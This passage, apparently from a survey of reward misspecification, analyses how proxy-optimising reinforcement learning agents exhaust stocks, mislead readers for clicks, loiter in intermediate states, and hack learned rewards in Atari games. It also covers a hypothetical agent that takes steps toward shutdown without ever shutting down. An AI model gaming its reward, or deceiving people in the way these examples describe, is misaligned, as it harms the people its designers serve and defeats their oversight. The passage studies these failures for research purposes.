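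The theorem accounts for the resources used in extraction, since a "cheap lunch" must return what it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example, because they return the energy that goes into making them. But their definition requires every step to return what it used, so panels that took a year to do so would not count. Extraction can also use too much energy to be worthwhile. If reaching the four bits in the second region took five units of energy, the agent would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that stripping the Earth would take too much energy, given that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around a hundred million joules in living matter. Those figures measure the energy present, whereas the theorem depends on what is left after subtracting the energy used to collect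 it. Taking centuries would not reduce the agent's utility, because the model lets it act in every region at once and counts only the final state.

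## When an agent uses up a stock over time

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, only the final state of the world counts, so the agent gains nothing by acting sooner. Most reinforcement learning agents collect reward at every step and discount later rewards, and such an agent may use up at once a resource that could have supplied reward indefinitely. Two small models with invented numbers show when this happens. In the first, the agent can convert a whole stock in one action. In the second, it can take any amount, and the stock regrows from what is left. Returns in this section are discounted sums without the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so a steady reward of 1 per step has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

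### Converting a stock in one action

An agent writes a charity's newsletter, and the stock is the readers' trust. Each honest issue has a true reward of 1. The charity scores the agent on clicks, so an honest issue earns a proxy reward of $\alpha$, a fraction of the true reward. The agent can also send one misleading issue, which earns a proxy reward of $c$, has a true reward of 0, and makes every reader unsubscribe for good.

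Honest issues forever have a proxy return of $\alpha + \gamma\alpha + \gamma^2\alpha + \dots = \alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent misleads its readers if

$$c > \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

Waiting doesn't help it, because one more honest issue followed by the misleading one gives $\alpha + \gamma c$, which exceeds $c$ only when $c$ is below the same threshold.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 50. If the misleading issue would earn 51, the agent sends it, which raises its proxy return by 1 but loses the charity $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in true reward.

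| Discount factor | Proxy reward above which the agent converts | True reward forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 |

A more patient agent needs a larger temptation, but the loss grows in proportion because the charity is more patient too. If $\alpha = 0$, trust is an unmentioned attribute, and any positive $c$ is enough however patient the agent is, which agrees with the result for a fixed budget.

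The designers might also value the conversion. If it were worth $c$ to them, converting would be right when $c$ is above 100 and wrong when it is below. An agent that counts only half the value of the stock would wrongly convert whenever $c$ is between 50 and 100.

### Stocks that recover

Suppose instead that readers forgive, and the full readership is back ten issues after a misleading one. The agent can now mislead them every tenth issue, and it prefers this to honesty if $c$ exceeds $\alpha(1-\gamma^{10})/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 4.8 with the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. This threshold is about a tenth of the one without recovery, so the agent has more reason to mislead readers. Recovery reduces the charity's loss only if someone intervenes. If somebody notices after the first time and stops the agent, the loss is about 9.6. Otherwise the agent misleads readers again as soon as they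 return, and the charity still loses the full 100.

Permanent loss does further harm when designers are unsure what the stock is worth. Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, review the idea of option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Their example is a landowner who drains a wetland, later finds it was worth more than it seemed, and would have to pay heavily to restore it.

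In the one-action model, suppose the designers would gain 60 by converting the stock. The stock is worth either 1 or 0.2 per step, with equal probability, and they will find out which after one step. Keeping it forever is worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60$ on average, the same as converting it now. Waiting one step and converting only if the value is low is worth 79.8 on average. An agent with a fixed proxy ignores this benefit of waiting, since nothing its designers learn later would change its reward.

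### The end of the episode

Reinforcement learning often takes place in episodes, runs of limited length after which the environment resets. At the last step of an episode, the agent has no later reward to protect, so it compares $c$ only with $\alpha$ and converts if $c$ is larger.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 10$, an agent with an endless future sends honest issues forever, because $c$ is below the threshold of 50. In an episode of 100 issues, the same agent sends 99 honest issues and then a misleading one. If it could convert only a tenth of the stock at a time, it would start sending misleading issues ten steps before the end.

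In a simulator that resets, this behaviour does almost no harm, because the charity loses one honest issue and the next episode begins with all the readers back. Outside the simulator the readers don't return, and the loss measured from the last step is 100. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a designer who checks only the reward would miss the problem, as would one who watched only the first 99 issues, when the agent is honest.

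The agent has to know when the end is coming. If each issue has a 1% chance of being the last, and the agent doesn't otherwise discount, the problem is equivalent to an endless one with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent would keep the readers for any $c$ below 50. A clock or step counter that lets the agent predict the end removes that protection.

### A stock that grows back

The second model returns to the fishery, with gradual regrowth. The sea starts with 100 tonnes. In each step the agent lands some fish and leaves a remaining stock of $s$, which becomes

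$$G(s) = s + 0.1\,s\left(1 - \frac{s}{100}\right)$$

by the next step. A very small stock grows by almost 10% per step, growth slows as the sea fills, and it stops at 100 tonnes. The proxy reward is the harvest.

If $x_t$ is the stock before fishing and $s_t$ the stock after it, the harvest is $x_t - s_t$, and the next stock is $x_{t+1} = G(s_t)$. Substituting this into the discounted sum and collecting the terms for each $s_t$ gives

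$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (x_t - s_t) = 100 + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma G(s_t) - s_t\big].$$

Leaving $s_t$ tonnes in the sea costs $s_t$ now and brings back $\gamma G(s_t)$ in the next step. The agent can therefore choose the same $s$ every time, at the point where $\gamma G'(s) = 1$. In terms of growth alone, the condition is

$$0.1\left(1 - \frac{s}{50}\right) = \frac{1}{\gamma} - 1.$$

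The left side is the growth slope, the extra growth from leaving one more tonne. The right side is the agent's discount rate, the return it requires to postpone a reward. The solution is $s \approx 45$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 23.7 at $\gamma = 0.95$. At $\gamma = 0.90$ the agent requires 11.1%, but the stock never grows faster than 10%, so the agent catches all of it in the first step. It does the same for any $\gamma$ below $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$.

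Now let the true reward at each step be the harvest, plus 2 if $s$ is at least 20. The table uses the same discount factor for the agent and the designers.

| Discount factor | Remaining stock | Proxy return | True return | Best possible true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 44.9 | 300.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| 0.95 | 23.7 | 110.7 | 150.7 | 150.7 |
| 0.93 | 12.4 | 102.0 | 102.0 | 129.8 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 114.4 |

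Leaving the bonus out of the proxy does no harm in the first two rows, because the agent keeps more than 20 tonnes in the sea even without it. At 0.90 the designers would keep exactly 20 tonnes and earn 114.4, while exhaustion earns 100. The loss is larger at 0.93, even though the agent leaves 12 tonnes to breed. Partial depletion can cause a larger loss than exhaustion if the stock falls below the level that the true goal requires and the designers care more about the future.

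A loss of 14.4 out of 114.4 is modest, but the loss becomes severe when the agent discounts the future more heavily than its designers do. If the designers use a discount factor of 0.99 but trained the agent with 0.90, the best policy earns about 500 and the agent earns 100. Half of the missing 400 is lost bonus, and the other half is lost harvest, which the proxy counted but the agent discounted too heavily.

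If the designers added the bonus to the reward and left the discount factor at 0.90, the agent would keep 20 tonnes of fish and earn about 438 by the designers' measure. That would recover about 338 of the missing 400, because the fish kept for the bonus also breed. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would recover all 400, even with the harvest as the only reward.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. If the 10% growth takes a year and the agent acts once a day, the stock grows by at most 0.027% per step. The agent then exhausts the stock unless $\gamma$ is above about 0.9997, so even 0.999 is far too low.

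Episodes have the same effect here as in the newsletter example. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves a stock of 45 tonnes until the last step, then catches all 47 tonnes that the stock has grown to.

### Clark's result and the cost of harvesting

The slope condition has a long history in fisheries economics. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark published two articles on whether an owner might profit from extinction, *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation*. He showed that even a sole owner can have reason to take the last fish. The familiar explanation for overfishing was open access, where nobody gains by leaving fish for a competitor. Fraser and colleagues list open access among the factors behind extinction, but Clark's result does not require it, and an agent with a whole stock to itself can also exhaust that stock without any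 competitors.

In *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Non-Concave Production*, Olson and Roy credit Clark with the first analysis of extinction for stocks that grow slowly when small. In Clark's model, profit is proportional to the catch, and the outcome depends on the stock's discounted marginal productivity, $\gamma G'(s)$ in the notation above. Clark also conjectured, and other economists later proved, that there can be a critical stock above which the owner conserves the species and below which the owner harvests it to extinction.

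Extinction requires a discount rate that is high relative to the species' growth. It also requires, as Sinn reports from Clark's work, a price that stays above the cost of catching a fish even as the stock falls to zero.

Sources give different thresholds for the first condition. Cropper puts the usual threshold at the maximum growth rate. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes Clark as saying that extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the maximum reproductive potential. They can both be right if harvesting costs explain the factor of two. A fish left in the sea adds to growth, at a rate of at most $r$, and makes the remaining fish cheaper to catch. If costs rise ever more steeply as the stock falls but stay below the price, this saving is also worth less than $r$. Leaving a fish in the sea then returns less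 than $2r$ in total, so a discount rate above $2r$ guarantees extinction. Below $2r$, the outcome depends on the costs.

Costs can protect a stock well. Suppose the proxy is profit instead of tonnage, the price is 1 per tonne, and catching a tonne costs 20 divided by the number of tonnes in the sea. Fishing then loses money when fewer than 20 tonnes remain. An agent with $\gamma = 0.90$, which would exhaust the stock if it were scored on tonnage, now leaves about 35 tonnes. It stops well above the break-even point because leaving more fish makes the next harvest cheaper. If better equipment cuts the cost to a tenth, the agent leaves only about 8.5 tonnes, too few for the designers' bonus.

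A designer who scores the agent on catch alone unintentionally removes this protection. The protection may also be weak from the start. Sinn notes that fish scattered over the ocean become hard to find as they grow scarce, while animals that gather in schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch until the stock is gone. Many resources that a software agent can use up are closer to the anchovy, since sending the last message to a list of tired readers takes no more effort than sending the first.

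Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers doubt that harvesting alone often causes extinction, because a species costs more to harvest as it becomes rarer. One study they cite found that Tasmania's bounty scheme was unlikely to have wiped out the thylacine by itself. But they also note that buyers may pay more for a species because it is rare, which keeps hunting profitable. Rising costs don't always save a stock that starts just above Cropper's minimum population, either. If fishing is still profitable just below that minimum, extinction can be profitable even if catching the last fish would be infinitely expensive.

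Olson and Roy extend the slope condition to rewards that depend on the stock as well as the harvest. Let $R_h$ be the reward from one more tonne landed and $R_x$ the reward from one more tonne in the sea before fishing. A steady stock must then satisfy

$$G'(s)\left(1 + \frac{R_x}{R_h}\right) = \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

A proxy that counts only the harvest sets $R_x$ to zero. If the designers value a tonne in the sea at 5% of a tonne landed, then at $\gamma = 0.90$ they would keep about 21 tonnes in the sea, while the agent would keep none. If they valued it at less than about 1%, they would exhaust the stock too. Fraser and colleagues cite a model in which extinction is never optimal once the objective counts the value of biodiversity, but this result cannot hold for every way of counting that value.

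A large starting stock does not guarantee that the best plan will conserve it. In a numerical example by Olson and Roy, an extra unit of stock never adds more than 0.37 units of growth. At a discount rate of 45%, the best plan is still to conserve a large stock, though not a small one. At 47%, it is to exhaust both small and large stocks and conserve only those in between.

### Whether a patient agent conserves what it needs

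One objection is that a capable, far-sighted agent would not destroy something it depends on. This holds for the harvest in the second model, where an agent with $\gamma$ above 0.909 never exhausts the sea.

But the agent leaves only as much stock as maximises its proxy return. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the remaining stock rises towards 50 tonnes, where growth is fastest, but never exceeds this. Suppose the designers receive their bonus of 2 only if at least 60 tonnes remain. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves 45 tonnes and earns a true return of 300, while a policy that leaves 60 earns about 478. A gap remains even in the limit of no discounting, where the agent earns a true return of 2.5 per step and the policy that leaves 60 tonnes earns 4.4.

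Patience also does not help an agent that misunderstands the stock. Struben cites experiments with simulated fisheries and reindeer herds in which people persistently overexploited the resource, and links such failures to people misjudging feedback and delays. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to exhaust a stock to discover that the stock doesn't recover.

### Agents that stop when a resource runs out

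The strongest reason to conserve would seem to be an agent's own survival. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when a resource is gone. The agent starts with a budget $b$, each reward $R$ raises or lowers the budget, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so its value with a budget of $b$ at step $t$ is

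$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b, R)\big] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b').$$

The first term encourages gambling, because any loss beyond $b$ falls on somebody else, while the second encourages caution, because only a surviving agent collects future rewards. Which effect is stronger depends on the budget and the number of steps left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward. They also give conditions under which an agent with a small budget plays safe when many steps remain and gambles when few do.

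The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. The assistant can make a vague request for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the three actions are worth an average of 1, 8 and 9 to it. It gives the very detailed answer, although the user would be better off on average with the moderate one. With the same low budget and a long conversation ahead, it makes vague requests to build up patience slowly.

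A second example offers two coins. The silver one always pays \$1, and the gold one wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. The player starts with \$1. Over three rounds, a player who never pays debts does best by starting with gold, which gives an expected final wealth of \$6.88, compared with \$6.50 for starting with silver. The same plan leaves a principal who does pay the debts with \$1.25 on average, while three silver flips would leave \$4. Over ten rounds, the player chooses silver first because losing the first flip would forfeit too much.

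Jarne Ornia and colleagues put the coin problem to five language models released in 2024 and 2025. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold when encouraged to think at length and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two chose silver. The pattern fits the theory, but the researchers say they did not aim for statistically significant results. The evidence is weaker still because Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its transcript for the ten-round game, reached the right choice by counting the full \$10 loss against itself in the last round, which the rules as modelled don't allow. The prompt also didn't specify who would pay a debt.

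Penalties work poorly on such an agent. Changing the −100 to −1,000 makes no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10. The designers can increase the reward for the vague request, but then they get vague requests. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also suggest having the agent plan over a longer period. In one of their examples, it abandons the risky action once that period reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

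The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. A more important limit here is that the agent's budget is its own accumulated reward, not a separate resource that the designers need and the agent can convert into reward. The model therefore bears on exhaustion only indirectly. It does show that tying an agent's survival to a resource protects the resource only while the agent would lose enough of its future by running out.

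### Conditions that favour exhaustion

The following conditions make an agent more likely to exhaust a stock or make the loss worse:

- Conversion earns a lot compared with what the stock would go on earning under the proxy. In the one-action model this means that $c$ exceeds $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. Cheap harvesting has a similar effect.
- The stock grows back slowly. When the proxy counts only the harvest, the agent exhausts the stock in the second model if even the fastest growth slope is below $1/\gamma - 1$.
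- The agent discounts the future more heavily than its designers do, or acts in steps that are short compared with the time the stock takes to recover.
- The agent's episode ends before the world does, and the agent can tell when the end is near.
- The loss is permanent. A stock that recovers may tempt the agent more often, but the designers can still get it back if they intervene.
- The proxy doesn't need the stock, or needs less of it than the true goal does.

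## When the scarce resource is the agent's time

An agent can neglect the true goal without using anything up, by spending its time elsewhere. Time is limited in every environment because the shares in a state-visit distribution sum to one, so more time in one state leaves less for the others. This failure is easier to undo than an overfished sea, since the agent could leave the wrong state at any step and still pursue the true goal. But patience does not prevent it. Marklund and colleagues demonstrate the failure with average reward, which amounts to perfect patience and was enough to save the fish in the original fishery.

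### An example with three states

Their environment has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*.

| State | True reward per step | *Move* leads to | *Stay* leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | intermediate with probability $\varepsilon$, otherwise common | common |
| Intermediate | −1 | goal | intermediate |
| Goal | $M$ | common | common |

A sales agent might fit this description. On most days it waits for a customer, who appears with probability $\varepsilon$. It then spends a day preparing a quotation, which costs 1, and the next day it makes a sale worth $M$. It could also spend more days polishing the quotation.

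Let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one in the goal state. A cycle therefore takes 17 steps on average and earns $20 - 1 = 19$, so the average true reward per step is $19/17 \approx 1.12$, the highest of any policy. The general formula for this average is $\varepsilon(M-1)/(1+2\varepsilon)$. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, averaging −1.

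Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it is somewhat higher. An agent that stays there gives up the other 16 steps of the cycle, which earn 20 in total, or 1.25 per step, so it stays once the proxy reward there exceeds 1.25. The general threshold is $\varepsilon M/(1+\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the wait for a customer is much longer and the threshold falls to about 0.2.

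The agent's behaviour changes abruptly. With a proxy reward of 1.24 in the intermediate state, it earns the highest possible true reward, and with 1.26 it earns the lowest, so the true-reward loss jumps from 0 to about 2.12.

The agent spends no time on the goal itself because the proxy gives too much reward for a step on the way to it. The proxy leaves nothing out and still gives the full reward of 20 for reaching the goal, unlike the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which left out a task that the builder then neglected.

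Marklund and colleagues illustrate the effect with a proxy reward of $M/20$ in the intermediate state, and state that the agent remains there when $\varepsilon$ is small and $M$ is large. The size of $M$ makes no difference here, because $M/20$ exceeds $\varepsilon M/(1+\varepsilon)$ exactly when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/19$. Their diagram uses $\varepsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$. With those numbers, a proxy reward of $M/20 = 1$ does no harm, since the agent averages $21/17 \approx 1.24$ by moving and 1 by staying.

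### The geometry of feasible time shares

A drawing makes the threshold easier to understand. Take an equilateral triangle in which each corner stands for spending all one's time in one of the three states, and every other point stands for some division of time among them. Policies can reach only part of this triangle. At $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the feasible part is a thin triangle with these corners:

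| Policy | Common | Intermediate | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always move | 15/17 | 1/17 | 1/17 |

It is thin because no policy can spend more than $1/17$ of its time in the goal state.

The average reward weights each state's reward by the share of time the agent spends there. Maximising it therefore means going as far as possible across the feasible region in a direction set by the rewards, and at least one of the farthest points is always a corner. The switch is abrupt because a small change in direction can make a different corner the farthest. Marklund and colleagues show that the feasible region has flat sides and corners in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

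Going from the "always move" corner to the intermediate corner adds $16/17$ to the intermediate state's share. Of this, $15/17$ comes from the common state and $1/17$ from the goal state. The agent therefore gains proxy reward by staying if

$$16\,\tilde{R}(\text{intermediate}) > 15\,\tilde{R}(\text{common}) + \tilde{R}(\text{goal}).$$

The agent gives up time that was mostly worth nothing to it, so a small reward is enough to keep it in the intermediate state. The share of time it spends in the goal state falls by only $1/17$, but that takes the share to zero. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the feasible region is even flatter, and a smaller error in the proxy can move the agent to the wrong corner.

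### Conflation

Marklund and colleagues are interested in a particular reason why a proxy might overpay the intermediate state. The *value* of a state is the total reward, relative to the best possible average $\bar{R}^*$, that can be expected from that state onwards under the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$V(x) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(x_t) - \bar{R}^*\big) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\right].$$

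A state can have a low reward and a high value if it leads somewhere good. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, and with values measured from the common state, the numbers are:

| | Common | Intermediate | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 |

The intermediate state is worth almost as much as the goal state because it is one step from the goal, whereas an agent in the common state has a long wait.

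Conflation means giving proxy reward to a state because it leads to something good, as if the state were good in itself. Formally, a proxy conflates reward and value if there are numbers $k_1 > 0$, $k_2$ and $0 < \beta \le 1$ such that, for every state,

$$k_1 \tilde{R}(x) + k_2 = (1-\beta)\,R(x) + \beta\,V(x).$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ allow for a change of scale and a fixed addition, neither of which affects how the proxy ranks policies. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The definition assumes that $V$ is not just a rescaled copy of $R$.

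Theorem 1 covers proxies whose degree of conflation is at least some fixed $\beta_* > 0$, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof takes $\varepsilon$ below $\beta_*/3$ and $M$ above $9/\beta_*^2$, which for $\beta_* = 0.1$ means a goal worth more than 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, and solving the example directly gives the exact degree of conflation above which the agent stays in the intermediate state.

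| $M$ | $\varepsilon$ | Best average true reward | Degree of conflation above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 19.6 | 0.011 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.0015 |

A small $\beta$ need not mean a small error in the proxy, because reward accrues at each step while value is a sum over many steps. In the last row, however, the error is small. The proxy reward in the intermediate state has risen from −1 to about 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is 2,000.

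### Why rewards learned from choices conflate

Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps by hand, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards learned from human choices. In the usual method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learning algorithm models the person as adding up the reward in each clip and picking the first with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first clip's total minus the second's. It then fits the reward function that best predicts the choices.

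People probably judge a clip by more than the total reward within it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a small penalty for every step. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure and the other shows two steps towards it. The two-step clip has the lower total reward, but most people would prefer it because they imagine what happens next. Someone who believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappeared on the right might reasonably prefer the other clip. Marklund and Van Roy therefore propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward within the clip plus the value of the state where it ends.

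Theorem 2 describes what the usual learner infers if people choose by bootstrapped return with correct values. Each comparison shows two single transitions from the same state $x$, one to $y$ and the other to $y'$.

1. The person scores the clips at $R(x) + V(y)$ and $R(x) + V(y')$. The shared term cancels, so the choice depends only on $V(y) - V(y')$.
2. The learner explains the same choice by $\tilde{R}(y) - \tilde{R}(y')$.
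3. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal, because each difference corresponds to a different choice probability.
4. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, then $\tilde{R}$ equals $V$ plus a constant.

The learner has taken value for reward entirely, so the degree of conflation is 1.

In the three-state example with $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the person prefers moving to the goal over spending another step in the intermediate state about 89% of the time. The reward learned from these preferences is only 2.12 higher per step at the goal than in the intermediate state, when the true difference is 21. The learned reward is also 16.76 higher in the intermediate state than in the common state, when the true reward is 1 lower. An agent trained on the learned reward can get 16.76 per step by staying in the intermediate state,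 or an average of 2.10 by always moving.

By Theorem 3, the agent's average true reward is then −1 for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. This lower bound on $M$ is about 1.08 at $\varepsilon = 1/15$. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 3 requires neither a huge reward at the goal nor a long wait to reach it.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption here. A person choosing between clips whose values differ by 16.76 would pick the worse one about once in 19 million choices, so no real dataset would be large enough to measure the difference. The agent's behaviour doesn't depend on an accurate measurement, though. If the learner gets the 2.12 right, the agent will stay as long as the learner estimates the intermediate state's reward to be at least 0.15 higher than the common state's. The restriction to single transitions may matter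 more. Marklund and colleagues state that longer clips lead the learner to some mixture of reward and value, and that severe misalignment still follows, but they prove only the single-transition case.

Marklund and Van Roy address this by fitting a reward function and a value function to the choices at the same time. They prove that, under two axioms, a reward function learned this way ranks long-run outcomes as the person does, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. If the person wrongly believed that the treasure grid wrapped around, the learner would assign the left edge a high value but not a high reward.

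One of the axioms requires the person to imagine a future in which the effects of any clip eventually wear off. A person deciding whether to fish out a stock that never recovers does not imagine such a future, so the theorem doesn't cover that choice. Marklund and colleagues also warn that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult, and in their example a little remaining conflation is enough to cause the damage.

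### Where this could happen

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments with two properties:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Marklund and colleagues' evidence from trained agents comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. According to Marklund and colleagues, completing the level ends the game, so the agent can never return to the goal state, but it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. One trained agent did stand there. A video of the run shows a high proxy reward as the agent climbs,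 which they take as a sign of conflation. In Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and did not catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, which they attribute to a separate fault, a learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

These cases fit the pattern of behaviour better than they fit the explanation based on human choices. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's true score, so human foresight cannot have distorted those labels. The human annotators had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. A simpler possible reason for the misplaced reward is that each label covers a clip of 25 steps, and a learner given only totals may credit the frames that usually come just before a score. Ibarz and colleagues also found persistent reward hacking only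 when they stopped collecting new preferences and trained an agent on a frozen reward model.

Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist treating obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients often receive exposure therapy, in which they face a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and practise resisting the compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. Suppose a developer learns a reward from professionals' choices between therapy transcripts. The reward would probably favour short abstentions, because they lead towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the system might maximise its reward by prompting short abstentions forever without building up to longer ones. The developer would presumably notice and patch the reward, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the system might then settle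 on some other intermediate step. The problem depends largely on the reward stopping at the cure. If the system kept receiving reward for every month that a former patient stayed well, curing patients would continue to add to its reward.

They apply the same reasoning, again hypothetically, to an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

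Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem for environments with the two properties to future work. (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, discussed in the next section, uses a more general model.) They also acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example doesn't need the definition, because the inequality that determines whether the agent stays contains no values. Any error that overstates the intermediate state's reward by enough has the same effect, whether it comes from conflation, noise or a typo.

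### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

If designers reward only the final goal, which is the obvious precaution, an agent that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to find the reward. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, which can go wrong in the same way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for driving towards its destination and no penalty for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

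Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Stepping forward and then back earns 1 in total, and the agent can repeat this for ever. If a step back also subtracts 3, it gives −4, and the two steps total −2, as they did without any bonus.

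Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(x)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each transition from $x$ to $x'$ the bonus

$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$, because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term vanishes. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy unless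 the designer knows more about the environment.

With average reward, the bonus becomes $\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$, and its long-run average is zero for every policy. Ng and colleagues suggested the value function as a good potential. In the three-state example, with $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, that choice has the following effect.

| State and action | True reward | Average bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
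| Common, *move* | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Common, *stay* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate, *move* | −1 | 2.12 | 1.12 |
| Intermediate, *stay* | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Goal, either action | 20 | −18.88 | 1.12 |

Every right action now gives an immediate reward of $19/17$ and every wrong one gives less, so the agent can learn the best policy without looking ahead. The same values led to the worst policy when the proxy gave them as rewards for being in a state. Potential-based shaping instead rewards a change of state, so the agent gets a bonus of 16.76 once, when it arrives in the intermediate state, and no further bonus for staying there.

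A reward learned from human choices could take this form by accident. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suppose that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The usual learner then approximates the *advantage* of each action, which here is the total in the table minus $19/17$. The exact advantage, used as a reward, preserves the best policies, but an approximation may not. If errors give a positive total to some loop, a path that returns to its starting state, the agent may have a reason to go round it repeatedly. Whether learning from choices produces the trap therefore depends partly on how people choose. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which their account fitted human choices better than the usual one.

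Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward, so it cannot correct for anything that reward omits. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a fishery manager scored only on catch would still empty the sea of fish, whatever potential the owners added. Shaping also cannot repair a learned reward that already mixes in value, because the designer would first have to know which part was value.

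The guarantee also has technical conditions. If an episode can end, the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(x_T)$ doesn't vanish, and an agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. It also notes that the speed of learning still depends on the potential, so a poor choice can lose the benefit. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the information guiding the shaping in modern systems often changes during training.

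## How much true reward can be lost

The true-reward losses in the examples so far range from zero to unbounded. Calculating them required full knowledge of both reward functions, which the designers of a real system don't have. Several results bound the loss, or at least describe it, using less information.

### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the proxy reward never differs from the true reward by more than $e$ at any step. With returns again written as plain discounted sums, the true-reward loss then satisfies

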